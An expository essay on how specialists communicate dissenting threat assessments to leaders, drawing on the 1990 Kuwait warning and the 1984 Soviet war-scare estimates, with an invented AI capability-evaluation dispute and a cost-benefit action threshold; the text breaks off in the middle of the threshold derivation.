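# Communicating dissenting threat assessments to leaders who hold a different view

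## What a dissenting threat assessment is and why leaders discount it

A threat assessment is a judgement of how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, together with the evidence for it. Intelligence analysts make such judgements about foreign armies, and engineers make them about rockets. These specialists seldom have the authority to act on their assessments. The leader who does may already believe that the danger is smaller, larger, or of a different kind. The specialist then has to explain the disagreement early and clearly enough for the leader to act.

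By late July 1990, Charles Allen, the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, had concluded from images of Iraqi troops near the border that Iraq was going to invade Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush's national security team thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to get money out of Kuwait. Allen tried to change their minds about a week before the attack and failed, as Mitzel recounts in *When Will We Listen?* (1997), a study for the US Air War College. Richard Haass, then the Middle East specialist on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), disagreed with Allen. Haass recalled in *Desert Storm, the Last Classic War* (2015) that most of the administration saw the build-up as gunboat diplomacy, meant to frighten Kuwait into pumping less oil. Iraq seized the whole country on 2 August.

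### Warning, dissent and neighbouring terms

Allen was giving a warning, a threat assessment delivered to someone who could act on it in time. Two years later, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, distinguished warning from other intelligence work in his memorandum *Warning* (1992). To warn is to sound an alarm and imply that policy may have to change soon, whereas most intelligence only helps officials understand an issue.

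Allen was also dissenting. Dissent is a stated disagreement with a judgement or decision, made by someone who accepts the leader's right to decide. Haass described a clear example in an oral history interview for the University of Virginia (2011). On the night in the Gulf War when Iraqi missiles first hit Israel, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was ready to let Israeli aircraft retaliate, and he asked by telephone whether anyone objected. Haass, by his own account the most junior person in the room, said he did, because an Israeli attack was militarily unnecessary and could break the coalition against Iraq. The others came to agree, and so did the president. If they had not, Haass would have lost an argument about what was wise, but nobody would have broken a rule.

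A noncompliance report claims that somebody broke a rule. If an agency requires its editors to print minority views and an editor deletes one, the analyst's complaint is a noncompliance report, and an inspector can settle it by reading the rule and the draft. In July 1990, no inspector could have settled a disagreement about whether Iraq was bluffing. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, often under legal protection. An engineer who gives a regulator the test failures that a manufacturer concealed is a whistleblower. One person may dissent, report noncompliance and blow the whistle about the same danger, but it helps to keep these acts separate, because a leader who mistakes a disagreement for an accusation will start defending himself and stop thinking about the threat.

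A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a coordinated judgement of the US intelligence agencies. A Special NIE is one they write quickly on a single question, as they did in the 1984 dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* quotes Senator Frank Church, who called NIEs "the building blocks of national security policy" even though he was a severe critic of US intelligence. Ford adds that NIEs leave a record, so later officers can check how well the estimators served the people they advised.

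An AI capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm. For example, testers might ask the system to break into a replica of a company's network, then compare the result with the level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. The result is evidence for a threat assessment, but a full assessment also requires judging what the system could do outside the test, who would use it to cause harm, and how much damage would follow.

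### Missed threats and false alarms

An assessment can fail by missing a threat, which then arrives without anyone having acted on it, or by raising a false alarm about something that was never going to happen. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, since an analyst who waits for firmer proof raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. In his memorandum, Gates nevertheless asks for both few false alarms and warnings that neither analysts nor policymakers can simply brush aside. Better evidence might make both possible, but more caution or boldness from the analyst will not.

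False alarms are hard to count because a successful warning can prevent the event that would have proved it right. In 1961 the British government judged that Iraq was about to move on Kuwait and sent troops there first. Iraq did not invade. Mitzel counts this as a correct assessment, and he may be right, but the outcome would have looked the same if Iraq had never planned to invade.

Missed threats and false alarms also affect specialists and leaders differently. A warning officer who misses an invasion has failed at the one thing the job exists for, while one who raises a false alarm suffers some embarrassment and loses some credibility. The leader, not the officer, has to spend money and strain relations with allies to take precautions, which may also provoke the opponent they were supposed to deter. James Baker, secretary of state at the time, wrote in a memoir quoted by Mitzel that most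 American allies privately worried in the spring and summer of 1990 about Washington overreacting to Saddam. A missed threat also hurts the leader far more than the analyst, but the leader has to weigh each threat against all the others that other specialists are warning about. Leaders can also see that a specialist is safest when he warns often, so they discount his warnings.

A hypothetical example shows how far this discount can reasonably go. Suppose that 5 in every 100 border crises end in invasion. An analyst warns before 4 of those 5, a good record, but also before 19 of the 95 crises that do not end in invasion. Only 4 of the 23 warnings, or about 17%, are right. A leader who hears a warning from this analyst and thinks "probably not" is correct, and so is the analyst who says that the danger has more than tripled, from 5% to 17%. They can argue for a long time without noticing that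 they agree about the probability and disagree about how to respond.

### Why the leader is unmoved

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that major warning failures come primarily from leaders' psychology and much less from analysts' failure to detect the relevant data. Those in authority, he wrote, "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He expected such failures to recur, because evidence stays ambiguous, judgement stays ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster fade. He was also pessimistic about the standard remedies, which either take time that leaders do not have or create new problems as they solve old ones. One such remedy is worst-case analysis, but analysts who always report the worst case raise so many false alarms that leaders learn to ignore them.

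The Kuwait case only partly supports Betts. Allen's superiors did hear a correct warning and dismiss it, but Allen had also failed to convince other analysts. In the year before the invasion, according to a later CIA paper on strategic warning, the agency's analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Officials who had read those judgements had a reason to doubt Allen that had nothing to do with their own psychology.

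The evidence was ambiguous too. Bruce Riedel, who was at the CIA at the time, said in the Brookings Institution's *The Kuwait Crisis 25 Years Later* (2015) that his agency detected more than five Republican Guard divisions moving to the border within 48 hours of Saddam's threat of 17 July. Armoured divisions are easy to find in a desert, but Saddam's intentions were harder to establish, and the United States had no agents in Iraq who might have known them. Riedel also says that the CIA warned "pretty explicitly" that Iraq was not bluffing. But he was recalling his own agency's performance after 25 years, and a retrospective from the think tank CNAS (2015) describes a government-wide consensus that Iraq would not invade, which held until Iraqi troops crossed the border.

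Mitzel thinks the ambiguity came mostly from how observers read the signals. From a sample of Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press, he concludes that analysts should have treated invasion as a near certainty by 17 July. But he knew in hindsight which threats to look for, which weakens his argument. In April 1990 Saddam had threatened to make fire "eat up half of Israel" if Israel attacked Iraq, and Israel's intelligence service read this as an attempt at deterrence. Anyone who took all his rhetoric literally that spring would have focused on Israel rather than Kuwait. To show that the speeches were a reliable signal, Mitzel would have to count the threats that Saddam made and did not carry out.

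Ambiguity also encourages delay. In *Strategic Warning*, Cynthia Grabo describes a widely held belief that evidence of an attack gets better and more plentiful as the attack approaches. A leader who believes this sees no harm in waiting, because they expect a clearer warning later.

Leaders also discount dissent when it conflicts with a policy they already have. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the political scientist Robert Jervis's "Why Intelligence and Policymakers Clash" (2010) treats the George W. Bush administration's disregard of analysts' doubts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as only the latest example of a difficulty that presidents of every party face when they try to lead with confidence in an ambiguous world. Leaders have to persuade legislatures, allies and voters, which is hard to do while sounding unsure. A dissenting assessment introduces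 doubt just when they have committed themselves. In 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration was pursuing a policy towards Iraq that Haass calls conditional engagement, and accepting Allen's warning would have meant accepting that the policy was failing.

Bush also heard from Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia and King Hussein of Jordan, who all knew Saddam personally and told the White House not to worry. Riedel believes Bush weighed their word against the CIA's and decided the Arab leaders probably had a better sense of what was going on. Haass remembers that Mubarak was supremely confident in such predictions but often wrong.

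Leaders also know things that specialists do not, and specialists tend to underrate this. Bush had dealt with Mubarak and King Hussein for perhaps 15 or 20 years, in conversations Allen had not been part of. Such knowledge is real, but it can also mislead the leader who has it. Haass describes a 1989 meeting at which Bush raised Israeli settlements with Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir, who dismissed the subject as no problem. Bush took this as a pledge. Months later, Haass and the Israeli ambassador worked out that Shamir had only meant that the Americans were making too much of it. When Haass explained this to Bush, the president looked at him as if he were naive.

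### When discounting is reasonable

Bush had good reason for doubt in mid-July 1990: a year of contrary estimates, no source close to Saddam, and several experienced neighbours who agreed with one another. Leaders are entitled to discount a warning when most of the specialist's past alarms were false, the specialist's colleagues are unpersuaded, or the leaders have relevant information the specialist has not seen. They may also suspect that nobody could know the answer. The Wilson Quarterly reports that after the 1974 coup in Portugal, Henry Kissinger asked why Washington should have known better than the government that fell.

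Two things weakened these grounds by the end of the month. First, the Arab leaders' reassurances all assumed that Arab states do not invade one another, so several reassurances added little to one. Second, the build-up kept growing. Allen told Mitzel that it was "much more than was necessary" to seize the Kuwaiti share of a disputed oilfield. That was strong evidence against a limited land grab but weaker evidence against a bluff, since a good bluff also needs a frightening army. Fuel, ammunition and field hospitals would have been better evidence against a bluff, because a commander who only wants to scare his neighbour has less use for them. A leader who doubts a warning can at least ask which observation would distinguish an invasion from a bluff, and send someone to look.

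Discounting a dissenting assessment becomes unreasonable when leaders treat "probably not" as "no". A 17% chance of invasion may well justify moving some ships, depending on how the burden of moving them compares with the harm of being caught unprepared. That comparison sets the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking.

### How close the adviser should stand

If leaders discount warnings partly because specialists do not know what leaders know, one remedy is to bring the two together. American intelligence officers have disagreed about this since 1949, when Sherman Kent, a Yale historian turned intelligence officer, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Jack Davis, in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, considers it probably the most influential book ever written on US intelligence analysis. Kent held that analysts need ties to policymakers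 to be useful and enough distance from them to stay objective. He concluded that analysts must do most of the work of keeping the relationship going because they are "ever the junior partners", as Davis puts it in *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*.

Gates and Davis later argued that analysts should work more closely with policymakers, because an analyst who does not know which decision is pending, or which options the leader has ruled out, will write a sound assessment that nobody uses. Following this reasoning, Gates's 1992 memorandum requires warnings to be relevant to senior policymakers' interests and requires the warning staff in each agency to keep their fellow analysts informed of those interests.

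Analysts who keep their distance from leaders risk being ignored, while those who work closely with them risk losing their independence, either through open pressure to change an assessment (politicisation) or by coming to share the leader's assumptions. The Kuwait crisis illustrates both risks to some extent. Haass, who saw Bush's closest advisers every day, shared their belief that Saddam was bluffing. Allen, who was less close to them, saw the danger but could not convince them of it. The comparison is loose because Haass was a policy adviser and Allen an intelligence officer, and one crisis cannot establish a general pattern.

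British experience is also inconclusive. Analysts and policymakers work much more closely in the United Kingdom than in the United States. Lamanna (2011) attributes this to stronger American incentives to politicise intelligence, which push the two sides apart. The closer arrangement seems to have served Britain well in the 1960s. Mobley writes in *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s* that the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments had a "compelling effect" on contingency plans and on the readiness of forces facing Iraq. But Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 surprised London as much as Washington.

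Haass thought his post required him to pass on other people's views fairly and to add his own when he thought something was missing. Adding his own views too often would have lost him the trust he needed to pass on other people's, so he was careful about when he argued. He said that most of his regrets in government were about times he had kept quiet.

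## The 1984 dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack

The 1984 dispute was over whether Soviet leaders truly feared that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, or were only acting afraid to turn Western voters against new American missiles. People who doubted the official view spoke up that year, and one of their warnings reached the president, but the official view still took four years to change. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel that reviews the intelligence agencies' work for the president. Its members read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They sided with the dissenters, so their account is critical of the official estimates.

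Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were probably at their worst in 20 years. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October American troops invaded Grenada. NATO was about to install Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. The calculations were wrong because Soviet planners thought the missile had a range of 2,500 km. Its real range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had also been telling its offices abroad to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear strike, in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

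### The Soviet alert of November 1983

Every autumn NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons to its commanders in an exercise called Able Archer, which headquarters conducted by exchanging messages. In 1983 NATO changed the message formats and had the simulated forces move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier scenarios had started at the highest alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) was told that some American crews practised taxiing out of hangars with realistic dummy warheads. PFIAB dates the exercise to 7–11 November, while a British intelligence summary gives 2–11 November.

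Soviet forces usually responded to Able Archer by eavesdropping more and raising readiness at a few garrisons. This time, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland stopped routine flying for about a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Crews had assigned targets and were on 30 minutes' notice. Moscow also ordered KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases.

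Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw a fraction of this at the time. He described it years later in a letter printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021). On 5 November he read an intercept report about the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany. They had orders to arm one squadron in every regiment, which would have been at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to all of them. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, and his analysts took this to mean that it was loading a set of weapons it had never carried before.

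Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the alert level of real American aircraft in response. Perroots said the evidence did not justify it and that they should keep watching. He did not learn until December that the Soviet air army in Poland had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this on 5 November.

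Nobody was dissenting yet, because hardly anybody had the evidence. The most secret intercepts did not go to the centre in Germany that served Perroots's command. A Soviet holiday on 7 November made the absence of flights look normal. The formal warning system registered only one sign, around 9 November, when photographs showed armed fighter aircraft at an East German base. Analysts also habitually assumed that a unit's readiness had not changed when they knew nothing about it, a flaw that PFIAB mentions only in a footnote. In Washington, the president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the exercise, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, could not remember hearing of it.

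### The British warning and the May estimate

In March 1984 the British ambassador raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior official at the State Department. The Foreign Office was sure that something was wrong, though some officials in Britain's Ministry of Defence doubted it. The visit went badly. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), the ambassador was "not entirely clear about events", and the aide who knew the subject best was abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau held that the Soviets were running a huge propaganda campaign, and its officer gave Eagleburger a sceptical version of events designed, in the officer's words, to "discourage the British".

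Some Americans also suspected the Foreign Office of using the scare to get President Reagan to soften his speeches and delay the missiles. The suspicion was natural, because Soviet fear would have been a good argument for both. When a warning also supports the policy of the people giving it, they need evidence that is convincing regardless of who presents it, and the ambassador was too hazy about the facts to provide it.

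The US intelligence agencies wrote their first estimate on the question in May 1984, six months after Able Archer. Several officers told PFIAB that the estimate was meant to explain a run of strange Soviet actions, including a large naval exercise and an attempt to change the rules for flights to Berlin. The agencies did not set out to assess several years of reports about Soviet fear as a whole. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States. They thought each Soviet action had its own ordinary military or political purpose and that the talk of war was propaganda.

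Their best argument was that Moscow had raised the readiness of only selected air units during the November alert. A government that expected a nuclear attack would surely have readied all its forces, they reasoned, so Soviet leaders did not expect one.

This inference was weaker than it looked. The Soviet Union had not put all its forces on alert since the Second World War, so nobody in Washington had seen what a frightened Soviet leadership would do with modern forces. The estimators did not mention this history or describe the defensive steps they would expect from a government that feared an attack but did not want to provoke one. Some intelligence officials later told PFIAB that the alert might have been such a step, a careful improvement in readiness that avoided raising tensions. If so, the observation that the estimators treated as evidence against fear was about as likely whether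 or not Soviet leaders were afraid.

The estimators admitted that they had too little information on the thinking of Soviet leaders and had not been able to study in detail how Moscow had read NATO's recent exercises. Deep in the text, they even allowed that the war talk might reflect a genuine worry about an attack in the near future. But they did not soften the sentence at the front, the one a busy official would read, to reflect these doubts.

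### Casey's memo and the August estimate

A month later William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a memo with evidence for the opposite conclusion. The National Warning Staff, which looked for signs of approaching war, had compiled what Casey called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet government had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, converted tractor plants to build tanks, delayed troop rotations and called up more reservists. The warning staff believed that Soviet leaders had concluded "that the danger of war is greater" and would grow as more American missiles arrived in Europe.

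Casey also pointed to the hardship that Soviet preparations caused at home. Taking trucks away from the harvest or keeping soldiers past their discharge date reduces the food supply and creates discontent, while making speeches does not. He thought this gave Soviet expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness" that other intelligence reports had missed. This is a good argument against dismissing the concern as pure propaganda, but it does not establish that the Soviets feared an American attack, because they might have accepted the same hardship for a long-planned build-up or an attack of their own. Casey did not say which explanation he favored. He was unsure whether Moscow was preparing for a crisis or trying to influence American politics, and he described the indicators as signs of "increasing aggressiveness", which could easily lead a reader to think about what the Soviets might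 do next rather than what they feared.

Reagan found the events "really scary", according to McFarlane. He may have needed little persuading. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them (quoted in National Security Archive, 2025).

McFarlane was less convinced. He wondered whether the Soviets were trying to divide Europe from the United States over Reagan's missile-defence plans. He asked why, if they were really afraid, they had not raised the matter through diplomats. He also found it hard to believe that anybody could fear an American first strike, since he knew the idea was preposterous. That last reason is weak, because Soviet leaders did not know American intentions as he did and their fear depended on what they believed. The diplomatic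 silence was not much better as evidence, since Moscow had refused to deal with Reagan's personal emissary only months earlier and was hardly talking about anything. Despite his doubts, McFarlane was uneasy, because Americans returning from Moscow had told him of extreme paranoia there, and a close friend had heard Soviets speak of "going to general quarters".

He asked Casey for a new estimate, which was a sensible response to two contradictory assessments. But he asked for hypotheses about the political or military challenges that the Soviets might mount in the next six months, when the dispute was about what Soviet leaders believed. The estimators could answer his question at length without going back to the evidence about fear.

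In July somebody leaked Casey's memo to the *Washington Times*, which reported it in full. The next day the newspaper described a split among military and intelligence officials and wrote that the CIA tended to play down the danger. Some members of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, were already upset that Casey had sent the president an uncoordinated memo contradicting the May estimate, which all the agencies had agreed on. After the leak, any change of mind in August would have looked like a public defeat, though PFIAB does not claim that the leak hardened the members' position.

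The August estimate repeated the May judgement in almost the same words. It focused largely on whether Moscow would try to influence the November presidential election. It acknowledged that Soviet activity had been extraordinary over the past six months and listed many of the same signs as the warning staff, but explained nearly all of them as routine. Later events contradicted some of these explanations. For example, the estimate attributed new high-level command posts in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to a one-time exercise, but the posts were still operating long after the exercise ended.

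They were also sure that they would have noticed real preparations for war. But elsewhere in the same document they wrote that American methods could give at most one or two months' warning, and that they were less confident of spotting slower preparations in the economy and on the home front. The warning staff had been reporting these slower preparations.

The National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose post Charles Allen would hold in 1990, read the draft and objected that its judgements were too categorical for a question with such consequences. The rules did not let him comment in the estimate itself, so he wrote to the drafter. Censors have cut his words from the released version of PFIAB's report. His office's June memo had reached the president, but his August objection went to the drafter, and readers of the finished estimate could not know about it.

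He was also arguing from a weak position. Colleagues did not regard the warning job as good for a career, and warning officers generally came from the military on two-year assignments, with no training in Soviet affairs. They often lost disagreements with the Soviet specialists. The specialists had some reason to trust their knowledge, but they seldom knew much about warning, and the disagreement was partly about what the warning system could detect.

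### How the official judgement changed

The evidence that shifted opinion came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He fled the Soviet Union in July 1985 and brought the West a fuller account of RYaN, with documents from KGB headquarters. An American estimate on Soviet deception that same month expressed strong doubt that Moscow had planted its secret intelligence orders for the West to find, because the Soviets could not have controlled when such documents surfaced or what they revealed.

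The CIA circulated Gordievsky's material to only a few people in October 1985. When the *Washington Post* broke the story the following August, its sources said that many senior officials with long experience of East–West relations still had not heard of it. According to another estimate in December 1987, the top Soviet leaders had not considered a surprise attack a serious prospect.

In 1988 the agencies accepted that the fear had been real. They wrote that some Soviet leaders had seen an increased threat of war, and that the order to search for signs of an attack had come from "high-level political concern". But they put this finding in a tightly controlled annex to an estimate on Soviet intelligence services, which they had not written for policymakers. They had reason to keep it secret, since the KGB would have liked to know how well Washington understood it. In December 1988 the agencies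 issued a new edition of their widely read estimate on Soviet nuclear forces, which repeated their earlier doubts. An official without access to the annex would therefore have ended the year believing the view that the dissenters had disputed in 1984.

Perroots reopened the matter in a letter in January 1989, as he was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. He recalled that he had been "on a soapbox" about it for six months after Able Archer, cornering colleagues and suggesting that the exercise be moved away from the November holiday. He disputed the standard reassurance that the West would have detected more if the Soviet alert had been serious. He wrote that this might be "whistling through the graveyard", because Western collectors had been working as if in peacetime. He said it was uncertain whether war had been possible at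 all, but asked what would have happened if the Americans had raised their own alert that day.

Fritz Ermarth distributed the reply as chairman of the National Intelligence Council. He had been responsible for the May 1984 estimate as national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, and he added his own view that "the failing here was not grave". A CIA Soviet analyst and the director of the National Warning Staff, the office that had dissented five years earlier, wrote the reply. They said that Perroots had offered no new data that would change the strategic judgements, and that the 1984 and 1988 estimates had reached the same broad conclusions.

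This understandably puzzled PFIAB, since the 1988 finding accepted what the 1984 estimates had denied. PFIAB also noticed that the commentary credited the 1984 estimators with taking account of the deaths of three Soviet leaders, even though the third died seven months after the August estimate.

The reply, as printed in the State Department's volume, did concede that Washington had held relevant information that Perroots's command lacked, and it called his concern about this legitimate. It also pointed out, fairly, that DIA's analysts had agreed to the 1988 assessments while he was director. Perroots had run DIA, which helped write the estimates, for more than three years, and he made his fullest protest as he left. Even then, his complaint went to the man who had produced the first of the estimates. It got further because Perroots had also sent it to PFIAB, whose members had access to the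 files and no estimate of their own to defend.

### What PFIAB found wrong

PFIAB's members concluded that Reagan had received assessments that "understated the risks to the United States". They were more troubled that the estimators had settled on one interpretation, explained away the facts that did not fit, and never told their readers what would follow if it was wrong.

PFIAB argued that the analysts should instead have set out each serious explanation of Soviet behavior in full. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to stop the missiles. Factions in Moscow might have been exaggerating the danger for domestic reasons, such as shifting blame for a poor economy. Or Soviet leaders might really have believed that the United States was seeking the superiority it would need for a first strike. The analysts should then have given each explanation a rough probability and described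 the harm that could result from wrongly rejecting it. PFIAB called this method comparative risk assessment.

PFIAB conceded that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have considered propaganda or factional politics a more likely explanation than fear. But if Soviet leaders did fear an attack and NATO acted as though they did not, an exercise or a movement of forces might set off the Soviet warning system. Wrongly assuming that they were afraid seemed unlikely to start a war.

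This overlooks a drawback that worried officials at the time. If Moscow was bluffing, taking the bluff seriously might have delayed missiles that the alliance considered necessary, and would have taught the Soviets that bluffing worked. The objection is much weaker against small precautions, such as Perroots's suggestion of another week for Able Archer, which would have had almost no downside. The National Security Archive describes a March 1984 memo by Herbert Meyer, the National Intelligence Council's vice chairman, as evidence that some officials already thought it wise to tell Moscow about nuclear exercises in advance. The estimators could have justified a step like that by admitting only that the fear might be real.

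PFIAB wanted the writers of an estimate to explain the alternatives themselves and to list the future events that should make readers reconsider. It did not ask for more dissenting opinions. Its members wrote that an estimate is not the work of "a governmental debating society", and they did not want agencies competing in advocacy. They also did not want bland documents that hid what the writers thought.

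The events of 1984 partly support this. The British and the warning staff both dissented, and the estimators responded by restating their position. Neither dissent forced anyone to work out the consequences of being wrong. But the August estimate reached its readers without the warning officer's objection, so the episode cannot show that a printed dissent would have made no difference. McFarlane would at least have learned from it that the dispute he wanted settled was continuing.

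Better advice about method was available before the May 1984 estimate. In December 1983 a review panel working for Casey had studied failed estimates and blamed an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting". PFIAB did not think a reorganisation would end the habit, and expected estimates to improve only if policymakers insisted on better ones.

### Whether the dissenters were right

PFIAB admitted that part of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984. Historians have since found more evidence, and many reject the popular story that Able Archer nearly caused a nuclear war. The warning staff had made a much weaker claim to Reagan, that Soviet leaders thought the danger of war was growing. The May estimators denied that Soviet leaders saw an *imminent* danger, but they also wrote that Moscow expected a "more perilous" struggle over the rest of the decade, so they and the warning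 staff could both have been largely right.

Ermarth has continued to defend his estimate, arguing that the United States could "judge confidently" what kind of Soviet military activity it was seeing. The limited alert remains his side's strongest evidence. The historian Simon Miles agrees with him. In *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2021), Miles pointed out that readying a small part of the Soviet air force makes little sense as preparation for nuclear war, and that incomplete reports of armed aircraft do not prove that crews had loaded live nuclear weapons.

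Miles relies mainly on archives from the former Warsaw Pact. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he found that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. He quotes Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling the chief of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Andropov said they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. This is good evidence because he was talking privately to an ally, not trying to frighten Western voters. But he said it more than two years before Able Archer, and before the missiles arrived. Miles also names Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and several others who dispute the near-miss story. In their view, Soviet leaders never believed that the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first.

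If RYaN was still in its early stages, it could not have warned of an attack in November 1983 as the popular story claims. But that does not explain the air alert, because the chief of the Soviet air forces ordered it. Gordievsky did not know that the alert had happened.

Gordievsky's evidence about RYaN also supports both sides of the dispute. He never believed in an American attack, and he suspected that the whole campaign might be a political ploy inside Moscow. According to PFIAB, other KGB officers in London were just as sceptical, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The office kept sending alarming reports because headquarters demanded them. It passed on a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", and it reported a local campaign for blood donors because Moscow had listed blood drives as a sign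 of war. Headquarters singled out the blood report for praise. Some Soviet officers therefore also dissented, thinking the danger smaller than their leaders did, but their doubts were missing from the reports that reached people who could act on them.

The replies to the sceptics are based partly on Soviet military writing. The National Security Archive published a confidential General Staff article from February 1984, whose author complained that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that it was hard to tell them from preparations for large-scale aggression. He was writing three months after Able Archer and echoing his defence minister, so the article shows what worried the Soviet military in general, but not that anybody expected an attack on a particular day in November.

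Two people from the CIA also thought the fear was genuine. Fischer titled the conclusion of his CIA monograph, *A Cold War Conundrum*, "The War Scare Was for Real". Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis during the scare, was later more cautious. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that he did not think the Soviets were "crying wolf", and that they may not have believed an attack was imminent in November 1983 but did seem to think the situation was very dangerous.

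Gates's version fits the evidence best. It means that the warning staff were right in what they actually claimed, and that there is little support for the story that the two sides nearly went to war. PFIAB was sure that Able Archer had worried the Soviets but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". Its criticism of the estimators mostly holds even if Miles is right about everything, because they had none of his archives in 1984. They were confident about what Soviet leaders thought, while admitting that they had too little information about them.

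### The pages removed from the official history

Some of this evidence has since become harder to find. In February 2021 the State Department published Perroots's letter, the reply to it and a memo of McFarlane's recollections in an appendix to its official history of US foreign policy. The appendix's opening *Editorial Note* acknowledged "stark deviations" among American assessments of the scare. The National Security Archive then sued for a copy of the original letter. A judge ruled that the government could withhold it because the CIA "was not properly involved" in its publication, and an appeals court agreed in 2024.

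The State Department reissued the volume in 2025 without the 15-page appendix, although the appeals court had not told it to take down what it had already published. The *Washington Post* reported the removal that November, and an official told the paper that the department "was not required to provide public notice". The National Security Archive calls it the first known case of the department removing published documents from the series. The Archive had lost the lawsuit and is not a neutral party, but it has posted copies of the missing pages. The official volume still includes the British summary of how Able Archer changed in 1983, but not Perroots's account of what he did not know when he advised his commander to wait.

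## Working out what the disagreement is about

The two sides in 1984 mostly agreed about what the Soviet Union was doing but disagreed about why, while McFarlane asked what it might do next. Disputes about threats often mix up questions like these. A dissenter who separates them before the meeting can spend it on the question that matters.

The table below separates five questions for an invented case. An AI model broke into a replica of a company's network during testing. The test team wants to delay the model's release, but the leader does not.

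| Question | In the invented case | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did people observe? | In how many runs did the model break in, and did a tester help it? | Logs of the runs |
| What explains it? | Can the model find weaknesses by itself, or had it seen the solution in training? | A new network with unpublished weaknesses |
| How probable is each explanation? | Is a real ability 30% likely, or 5%? | Further tests, and how similar results turned out |
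| How bad would the outcome be? | What could criminals do with the model? | Records of past attacks |
| What should the leader do? | Release the model, restrict it or delay it? | The cost and effect of each option |

Suppose the leader thinks the model had memorised the solution. If the team responds by describing the damage that cyberattacks do, which she already accepts, she will conclude that the team has no answer to her doubt. The team will also have used up the time she had for this threat, because she has others to think about. If she instead believes the result but has promised the model to a customer by Friday, showing her more logs will not help, but proposing to release it only to that customer might.

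The team can quickly find the real dispute by asking the leader whether she would delay the release if she thought the probability of harm was 30%. If she would not, the disagreement is about how severe the harm would be or about the downsides of delay, and better evidence about the model will not settle it. The team should also ask itself whether it would still want the delay at 5%, because if so, it does not need to win the argument about probability.

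Disputes can be narrower than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger of AI to humanity examined their differences together. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) puts the two camps' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and 25%. But even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years, according to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These sceptics therefore disagree with the other camp partly about how soon AI could become that dangerous, which calls for different evidence than whether it ever could.

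*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists made on a podcast, also concludes that the two groups differ mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over moral values. It covers only the reasons they gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views.

Finding the source of a disagreement does not usually end it. The forecasters and specialists converged very little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. A dissenter with half an hour of a leader's time should expect less change. But people can often agree on what to do while still disagreeing about the danger.

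### The action threshold

Suppose that a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would prevent a fraction r of the loss. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is pL. With it, the leader pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the precaution cannot prevent, so the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The precaution is worth taking when this total is the smaller of the two:

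C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL. Dividing by rL then gives the action threshold, the probability above which the leader should act:

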